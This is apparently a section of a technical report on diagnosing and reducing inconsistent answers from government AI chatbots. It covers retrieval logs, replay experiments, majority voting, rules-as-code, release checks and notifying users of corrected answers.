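| The complete prompt sent to the model | Software may have shortened or dropped a passage |
| Results of routing and output checks | A refusal may have come from a check and not from the main model |
| Time, final reply and a reference number | These link the log to the user's own copy |

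An identifier alone is not enough to show what text was retrieved, because a department can change the text it refers to. The complete prompt also matters, because a passage can rank third in retrieval and still be left out of the prompt. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) therefore treats "packing", the step that fits passages into the prompt, separately from retrieval. The chat ID that AI Answers already displays below its replies could serve as the reference number.

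Copies of the index also help to tell the causes apart. *Test Opensearch Cluster* (2025) records a decision to copy GOV.UK Chat's live index every night for developers' experiments, and *govuk-chat* also directs developers to a frozen copy for testing. With a frozen index, an operator can try a new model without website edits affecting the results. The log should still store the retrieved passages, because a nightly copy can't reproduce an answer given at 3 p.m. if a department edited the page at noon.

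Comparing two log entries often reveals the cause before anybody runs a replay:

| Difference between the two entries | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The same passage has different text | Somebody edited the page |
| An old passage is missing from the index | Somebody withdrew the page |
| A new passage ranks higher, and the old similarity scores are unchanged | Somebody published a page |
| The same sentences fall into different passages | A new way of cutting, or a new subheading |
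| Nearly all the similarity scores differ | A new embedding model |
| Similarity scores match, but the final order differs | New ranking weights |
| The search text differs | Earlier messages, or a change in how the software prepares searches |
| The complete prompts match | A new model, a changed setting or chance |

If a logged passage differs from the official page at the time, the index probably missed an update.

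### Replaying the question

When both the passages and the model have changed, the operator has to test them separately. The method is to run the question many times with each combination of old and new:

- **Old passages and old model.** Any differences between these runs are due to chance.
- **New passages and old model.** Comparing these runs with the first set measures the effect of retrieval.
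- **Old passages and new model.** Comparing these with the first set measures the effect of the model update.
- **New passages and new model.** These runs should match what the public now gets. If they don't, the log is missing something that matters.

The prompt and the other settings stay fixed throughout, and the operator should mix the four kinds of run in random order.

Suppose the operator replays the heating question 100 times in each combination and counts the replies that give a flat "no". These numbers are invented.

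| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Old passages | 4% | 10% |
| New passages | 30% | 76% |

With the old passages and the old model, 4% of people would get the wrong answer by chance. The new passages alone raise that rate by 26 percentage points, and the new model alone raises it by 6. If the two effects added up, the rate with both changes would be 36% (4 + 26 + 6), but it is 76%. The extra 40 points are an interaction, an effect that appears only when both changes are present.

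An interaction like this could easily arise. The old model's training data may have included the rule that other income counts, and its answers may often have included that rule even when no passage did. If the new model relies more strictly on the retrieved text, it will perform nearly as well as the old one when the exception is among the five passages, and much worse when it isn't. The margin of error for the interaction is about plus or minus 14 points with 100 runs per combination, and about 32 points with 20.

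Blaming a fixed share of the errors on either change would be misleading, because the split depends on which change came first. If the passages changed first, retrieval appears to account for 26 percentage points and the model update for 46. If the model changed first, the update appears to account for 6 and retrieval for 66. The operator should publish all four figures. The table is still clear enough to guide repairs, since restoring the missing passage would cut the error rate from 76% to 10% without any change to the new model.

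A third change, such as a new prompt, doubles the number of combinations to eight. If that is too many to test, the operator can start from the present system and restore one old part at a time. This finds a repair but can miss interactions between parts that the operator never restores together.

A replay can show less once the old model is retired, because nobody can run that model on the new passages. Stored replies can still stand in for the first combination if there are enough of them. In the invented example, the operator could still learn that the update added 6 points with the old passages and that the new passages then added 66. It could not learn that the old model would have done much better with the same gap in the text. An operator that knows a retirement date should therefore run the old model on the new passages before then.

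To diagnose a whole test, the operator replays every question in each combination and compares the results using the same paired test as for drift. The replay should include questions whose answers did not change, because two faults can cancel out. For example, a new model might supply an exception that the retrieved text has just lost, and the problem would not show until the next update.

### Testing without logs

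An outside tester can't replay old passages but can still narrow down the cause, and the best clue is the links below a reply. GOV.UK Chat can link to a particular part of a page, so the tester should save the full address, not just the page title. If the link to the section on income disappears on the day the answer changes to "no", retrieval is a likely cause, though not a certain one, because the model may have received the passage and not used it. Links to general topic pages are much less useful. The people who marked AI Answers' third trial most often criticised it for citing such pages instead of the specific page the user needed.

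If an answer changes within hours of an edit to its source page, and answers on other subjects stay the same, the edit probably caused it. The tester should save the page at every test, since the date shown on it may not change after a small correction. How the operator corrects answers can also make one explanation more likely. The Government Digital Service says it can't make fixes aimed at particular questions because GOV.UK Chat covers so many subjects, so an isolated change in one of its answers is more likely to come from the text than from a patch. In New York or at Cal Fire, where staff corrected individual answers, an isolated change would be much weaker evidence that the text had changed.

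Control questions, whose source pages have not changed between the two tests, give firmer evidence. Suppose a tester asks 60 questions, and departments have edited the source pages for 20 of them without changing the rules themselves. The other 40 are controls. Nine of the 20 answers change (45%), as do four of the 40 controls (10%). If the edits made no difference, nine or more of the 13 changed answers would fall among the 20 by chance only about 0.3% of the time. The edits therefore explain much of the change. If 45% of the control answers had changed too, the tester would look for a cause that affects the whole system, such as a new model.

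But the passages retrieved for a control question can change even when its source page hasn't, because a new page on a related subject can displace one of them, as the payment dates did. For each control, the tester should search the official site for recent pages on the same subject and set the question aside if there are any.

A tester can also paste the missing rule into the question. If the chatbot then answers "it depends", the model can apply the rule when it has the text, which makes a retrieval fault more likely. This evidence is limited because the pasted words also change the search and may bring back the missing passage. The models tested by Sobhani and colleagues also mostly accepted even a wrong rule when it came with the question, so agreement with a pasted rule shows little about how a model treats official passages.

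A tester cannot tell some causes apart from outside, however many questions they ask. A new embedding model, a new language model or a rewritten prompt can each change answers on every subject overnight. If an operator introduces two of these on the same evening, an outsider can establish the date and size of the change but not what each contributed. The tester should report a change in the chatbot, without naming the model as the cause, and send the operator the exact times, full replies and any chat IDs so that its staff can look up the retrieved passages.

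## Ways to make answers steadier, and what each costs

An operator that knows why an answer changed can choose a remedy for that cause. No single measure deals with every kind of variation:

| Measure | Chance and rounding | Wording | Model updates | Changes in official text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved fixed answers | Removes | Reduces | Removes | Hides until staff edit the answer |
| Stored answers | Removes for identical questions | No effect | Delays | Lets through |
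| Fixed settings and serving | Removes | No effect | No effect | Lets through |
| Majority voting | Reduces | Little effect | No effect | Lets through |
| Training for consistency | Uncertain | May reduce | No effect | Lets through |
| Formal rules | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces | Hides until staff edit the rules |

Handing the question to a person avoids all four, but people also give different answers.

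### Fixed and stored answers

An approved fixed answer is a reply that staff wrote and a specialist checked in advance. Software identifies the person's question and shows the matching reply. GCcollab's *AI Project Support Toolkit* describes a Canadian government service like this, in which one tool identifies the user's intent, another returns a templated answer, and others can connect the user to a live agent.

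Scripted chatbots such as Canada's Charlie answer every question with fixed answers, but an operator can write fixed answers for only the twenty most dangerous questions and let a language model answer the rest.

Matching is the weak point. If the software recognises 95% of questions about eviction deadlines, the other 5% still go to the language model. A wrong match can do more harm than a missed one, because the reader gets a polished answer to a different question. Printing the matched question above the answer gives the reader a chance to notice the mistake.

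The Government Digital Service rules out fixes for particular questions because GOV.UK Chat covers so much. That is a good reason not to repair a chatbot one complaint at a time, but it is a weaker argument against writing fixed answers for the few deadlines that people could lose their homes by missing.

A stored answer is a reply the model wrote earlier that the software shows again to the next person who asks the same question. The software should delete it when a source page changes. GOV.UK's publishing system already sends a message to GOV.UK Chat's index about every edit, and that message could also trigger the deletion. A new page can change the right answer even if nobody edits the old one, so stored answers also need a maximum age, perhaps a week. The software should store a reply only if the question is the first in a conversation and contains no personal details. Otherwise, one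 person's circumstances could shape another's answer.

Storing a reply can also preserve a random error. If the model gives the wrong deadline in one reply out of five, there is a 20% chance that the stored reply is wrong, in which case everyone who asks gets the wrong deadline until the reply expires. The operator can avoid this by generating twenty drafts, checking each distinct operative answer and storing a correct one.

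### Fixed settings

An operator that runs its own servers can fix the random seed and use batch-invariant serving so that identical requests get identical replies. Setting the temperature to 0 does not guarantee this on its own.

The main drawback is speed. Gond, Kamath and colleagues object in *LLM-42* that batch-invariant serving slows every request, even when few of them need identical replies. Switching off batching is simpler, but they report that it severely cuts the number of requests a server can handle. An operator could instead keep one such server for questions about deadlines and sums.

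Fixed settings can improve a chatbot's test results more than they improve its service. Suppose a chatbot gives the wrong deadline in a tenth of its replies. With a fixed seed, thirty repeats of one wording will all match, but another wording may get a different answer. Roughly a tenth of wordings might now get the wrong deadline every time, so about as many people would be misled as before. A tester has to try many wordings to find these errors.

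### Majority voting

With majority voting, the software asks the model the same question several times and uses the most common operative answer. Suppose each run is right with probability *p*, the runs are independent, and there is only one possible wrong answer. For five votes, the chance that the majority is right is:

10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵

The three terms are the chances of exactly three, four and five right answers. If *p* is 0.8, they are 0.205, 0.410 and 0.328, which add up to 0.94.

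| Chance that one run is right | 3 votes | 5 votes | 9 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | 94% | 98% |
| 60% | 65% | 68% | 73% |
| 40% | 35% | 32% | 27% |

With five votes, the chance that two people get different answers falls from 32% to 11% in the top row and from 48% to 43% in the bottom row. Answers in the bottom row become steadier only because more people get the wrong one.

Experiments show the same split. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) had a language model repeatedly judge whether AI agents' coding work met various requirements. For about a fifth of the requirements, a single run was usually wrong. On these, the share of correct verdicts fell from 10.5% with one vote to 4.4% with five and zero with nine. The zero partly reflects the method, because the researchers appear to have used the same nine runs to identify these requirements.

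Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, gave two small models 198 graduate-level science problems. Voting over 64 replies raised average accuracy from 34% to 37% for one model and from 27% to 31% for the other. But it lowered the chance of a right answer on 57% of the problems for the first model and 66% for the second. The averages still rose because a minority of problems had large gains. Questions about a deadline printed on an official page should be much easier, so voting should reduce accuracy on far fewer of them.

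Voting can't choose an answer that no run has produced. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026), the majority answer among 16 replies was right 78% of the time. When it was wrong, the right answer appeared among the replies in only 43% of cases.

The runs are rarely independent, either. If retrieval misses the passage about which income counts, all five runs read the same incomplete text and may well make the same mistake. *Odds Law* (2026) calculates that with a correlation of 0.1 between votes, even a thousand votes are no more precise than about ten independent ones.

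Using several models has limited benefit. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. The majority answer was right on 84% of questions, below the best single model's 91%, although at least one model was right on 98%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

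The formula's assumption of a single wrong answer can be too pessimistic, because the right answer can win with less than half the votes if the wrong ones are scattered. But Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched reasoning on and off in two models and found that two wrong answers were more likely to match with reasoning on in all ten comparisons. Reasoning also reduced the share of problems on which most replies were wrong, from 37% to 14%. An operator may therefore gain more from switching reasoning on than from adding votes.

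Taking five votes also means paying for five replies. The software can generate them at the same time, but the user has to wait for the slowest.

### When a steady answer is wrong

All these measures can make a wrong answer more common or make it last longer. They can also remove the warning people get when they ask twice and see two different deadlines. If they get the same wrong deadline both times, they have more reason to trust it.

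Steadier answers also make errors harder to catch with software that looks for disagreement between replies. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied errors that a model repeated in all 15 extra replies to a question. Larger models made fewer errors that varied between replies, but no fewer repeated ones. A detector based on semantic entropy, which measures how much replies differ in meaning, scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on the varying errors and between 0.36 and 0.54 on the repeated ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.

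A second model may catch some of them. A larger Llama model repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which one Qwen model had repeated an error. The two studies measured different things, so this result is hard to compare with the Colombian one, though it looks more hopeful. Tan and colleagues used open-ended questions and counted only errors that the second model also made consistently. The Colombian questions offered three wrong options, some designed to tempt, and the comparison covered only models that were already wrong.

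Rabanser and colleagues defend steadiness on the usual grounds that a consistent error is easier to find and correct. If a chatbot always gives the same answer to a question, staff who correct that answer also know that nobody will get the old one again.

A steady error misleads everyone who asks until the operator corrects it. Suppose 100 people a month ask a question. An error in a tenth of replies misleads ten of them, while a steady error misleads all 100. Making the error steady therefore reduces the total harm only if the operator then finds and corrects it more than ten times as fast, for example in under one month instead of ten. That is realistic if a specialist reads the answer before release, but much less so if the operator waits for complaints, because people who believe a wrong answer have no reason to complain until it harms them.

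An operator should therefore check an answer against the answer key before making it steady. If a question gets the right answer in only 40% of runs, voting will make the result worse, so the operator has to fix the retrieval, the prompt or the official page first.

### Training a model to be consistent

*Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization*, from December 2025, trains a model to respond similarly to equivalent questions, whereas voting and stored answers leave the model unchanged. The researchers paired real questions about jobs and investments that differed only in whether the writer was male or female.

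Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) has the model write several replies, scores each one and compares each score with the group's average. If four replies score 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3, the average is 0.6, so training makes replies like the first more likely and replies like the last less likely. Here the score combined how much information a reply contained with how closely the male and female versions matched on that measure.

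The measure was Shannon entropy, which is higher when a text uses a wider and more even mix of symbols. The researchers trained Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, and compared averages before and after:

| Subject | Before: male, female | *p* before | After: male, female | *p* after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 4.56, 4.62 | 0.07 | 4.56, 4.56 | 0.84 |
| Investments | 4.35, 4.56 | 0.16 | 4.45, 4.48 | 0.72 |

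Both gaps narrowed, but neither was statistically significant before training, so the narrowing is weak evidence that training removed a real difference. Results for single questions were also mixed. The gap on a question about leaving a government pension for a pay rise was almost zero before training and clear afterwards, though one result like this among about fifty questions could be chance.

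The bigger problem for answers about rules is that entropy ignores a reply's meaning. "You have 30 days to contest this fine" and "You have 60 days to contest this fine" have the same entropy, so the training would reward a model for telling one driver 30 days and another 60. A version for official chatbots would have to score operative answers against an answer key, because the model could otherwise learn to give the same wrong answer every time.

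The researchers did not test a chatbot with retrieval. Training also requires access to the model's parameters or a vendor's training service, and the operator would have to repeat it for each new model.

### Letting a program apply the rule

For some rules, the model can collect the facts and pass them to an ordinary program that applies the rule. The program for the heating payment would add up the person's taxable income and compare the total with £35,000. If someone mentions only a £33,000 pension, the model fills in that figure and leaves "other taxable income" blank. The program can't finish while that field is blank, so the chatbot has to ask for the missing figure instead of immediately answering "no".

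In *Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules*, Nair, Lipka and Daly (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 translate written policies into logic programs. For each question, a smaller model then extracted the facts without seeing the policy, and a solver calculated the result. On 300 questions about airline baggage fees, the three larger models got 94% to 100% right. When the same models read the policy and answered directly, they got at most 38%. Rewording the questions in six ways lowered the program-based scores by no more than three percentage points. The method also used about a tenth as much text per question, because the model did not have to read the policy. Today's best models would probably do better at answering directly, so the program would help them less.

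The tax results show how this approach fails. All four models scored 31%, even though they differed greatly in ability. The most likely explanation is an error or gap in the logic program they shared, and Nair and colleagues acknowledge gaps in some of their programs. A public service with that program would mislead more than two-thirds of its users, whichever model it used. On workplace rules that required judgement, the program made no consistent difference.

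Careful checking can remove such faults. In *Law And Order*, Han, Takashima and Wei (2026) had a model turn tax forms into programs, compared the results cell by cell with returns prepared by people, and repaired the errors. The programs then got all 51 new returns right, while the best model alone got 66% right. In *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) used real penalties for tax errors to estimate the cost of a similar system, and found it was well below what filers pay on average.

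Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* reports four experiments from an earlier project at Georgetown University's Beeck Center. The experiments ran between June 2024 and February 2025 and mostly used GPT-4o to work with the rules for US food and health benefits. Without official documents, the model got none of the states' income and asset limits right, though it got every citizenship and work requirement right. A simple request for a program produced unusable code. Detailed instructions worked best, but the output was still only partly correct. The researchers concluded that people had to write a template of the rules for the model and review the result. Newer models write far better code, but someone still has to confirm that it matches the law.

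Programs may help most with nested exceptions. Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested rules of the form "A is required unless B applies, unless C overrides B". In March 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 failed seven cases under an invented law on certifying spacecraft, and ten more runs of each produced no right answers. A prompt that warned about the problem cut the missed exemptions from seven to four, but also made the model grant 20 exemptions it should have refused. By April most of the original failures had disappeared under the same model name, so accuracy had improved but the March results were no longer a reliable guide to the model's answers. Simpson and colleagues sell a rule engine, which got all 225 of their cases right. That result shows that the engine follows its encoded rules, but doesn't show that those rules match the law.

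Amazon sells a check that runs after the model has written a reply. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) describes how it uses formal logic to validate the output. AWS says the checks can also flag ambiguous replies, and gives a verification accuracy of "up to 99%". That is the company's own figure and a maximum, so operators still have to measure accuracy on their own rules. HKU SPACE's *Build verifiable explainability into financial services workflows with automated reasoning checks* (2025) warns that the method needs precise definitions and doesn't suit decisions that call for human judgement. It could check a parking deadline, for example, but not whether a hospital stay excuses missing one.

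### Handing the question to a person

Questions that involve discretion should usually go to a person. An operator can also hand over questions that the chatbot answers inconsistently, for example by generating three replies to each question and passing it to staff unless all three match.

A chatbot can generate three replies to each question and pass the question to staff unless all three match. If each reply independently has an 80% chance of being right and there is only one possible wrong answer, all three match for 52% of questions. The matching answer is right 98% of the time, but staff have to handle the other 48% of questions. If each reply has a 95% chance of being right, staff handle 14%. If the chatbot gives the same wrong answer every time, the question never reaches staff, because all three replies match.

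Staff can give wrong answers too, as the audit of Canada's tax phone lines showed. Agents need the same answer key as the chatbot. Otherwise, a person transferred to an agent may wait a long time and get a different wrong answer.

### A check before each release

Any change to the model, prompt, index or fixed answers can undo earlier repairs, so the operator should test the new version before the public gets it. It first has to decide which answers may not change. Suppose a benefits chatbot has a test set of 200 questions:

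| Questions | Test | Limit | Who signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 on evictions, appeals and other serious matters | 30 runs each, in several wordings | No wrong answers; the operative answer changes only if the key does | The official responsible for the rule |
| 180 others | The old and new versions, with equal numbers of runs | At most eight questions go from right to wrong | The service manager |

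The limit of eight depends on the chatbot's ordinary variation. The operator runs the old version twice and counts how many questions go from right to wrong by chance. If the average is four, a limit of eight will block a harmless release about 2% of the time. Changes from wrong to right don't count against the release, but the published churn figure should include them. Someone should read every change from right to wrong, even when the total is within the limit.

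The limit for the 20 serious questions is very strict. If a chatbot gets each of them wrong in 1% of runs, it has a 99.8% chance of at least one error in 600 runs. An operator that can't meet the limit should answer those questions with fixed text or a program, or send them to staff. It needs the same fallback when a vendor retires a model, because it can't keep using the old version.

The official responsible for the rule and the service manager should both sign off a change to the chatbot, rather than the developer who made it. The official can judge whether an answer is legally right, and the manager can judge whether the remaining errors are acceptable. Their signatures should go into the release record with the test results.

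Canada.ca's *Reference checklist for AI help applications* tells teams to test for accuracy, show prominent source links, provide chat IDs and keep audit logs. It sets no limit on changed answers and doesn't say who approves a release or how to correct answers that people have already received. Canada.ca's *Iterative design for AI help applications* warns that the underlying models can change. It recommends building test questions from the comments people leave on government pages, which number up to 4,000 each weekday. It also suggests giving early versions to call-centre staff, who would immediately recognise many wrong answers.

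The Government Digital Service comes closer to a release rule for GOV.UK Chat. Each change should improve at least one of six criteria, including consistency, without making the others worse. But the agency hasn't published a threshold for what counts as worse, so outsiders can't tell how many changed answers would stop a release.

### Telling people about a corrected answer

Correcting a chatbot does nothing for people who acted on its old answer. The operator should search its logs for conversations with the wrong operative answer, starting with those of people who can still avoid a loss. If the chatbot gave 60 days for a 30-day deadline, the operator should check conversations from the past month first.

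The operator can message logged-in users and post a dated notice on the chatbot's page for anonymous ones: "Between 3 and 17 June, this service told some people that they had 60 days to contest a parking fine. The limit is 30 days." The notice should explain what to do if the deadline has passed and let people look up their conversation by its chat ID. None of this is possible if the operator has deleted the log, so the operator should keep logs for at least as long as the longest deadline the chatbot explains.

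### What warnings and sources can do

Every reply about a rule should give the date the answer was checked, the period it applies to and a link to the exact section of the official page. The software should take that link from the retrieved passages, not from the model's memory. Manrique and colleagues tested models without access to documents and found that only 53% of the numbered legal provisions the models cited were correct. Nearly all the others were real provisions that did not support the claim, so a reader would have had to open them to notice the error.

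Tone is also a poor way to judge whether an answer is correct. In the same study, how relevant an answer seemed to the question was almost unrelated to its correctness.

A general warning that AI can make mistakes appears under right and wrong answers alike, so it can't help users tell them apart. A statement about the particular answer, such as "This depends on your other taxable income, which you haven't mentioned," is more useful. Under Canada.ca guidance, departments should tell users about an application's limits and possible mistakes, and they could use either or both kinds of notice to do so.

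Labels can also make people trust an answer more. In July 2024 the Canadian Digital Service's *AI trust study* (2025) showed 1,513 Canadians the same text with and without a note that AI had produced it, and 68% of them trusted the version with the note more. At least one of the notes they could choose from added that experts had reviewed the text, which may explain much of the result. An operator that adds "AI-generated, reviewed by experts" to its replies could therefore make people trust them more even if nobody has checked them.

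The study asked people which text they trusted, not whether they would check a deadline before acting on it. An operator can measure checking by showing a warning to a random half of its users and counting how many in each half open the official page. If 12% normally open it, the operator would need about 2,000 users in each half for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 15%. A short follow-up survey should also ask what deadline or sum users believe is correct, because opening the page is only a first step.
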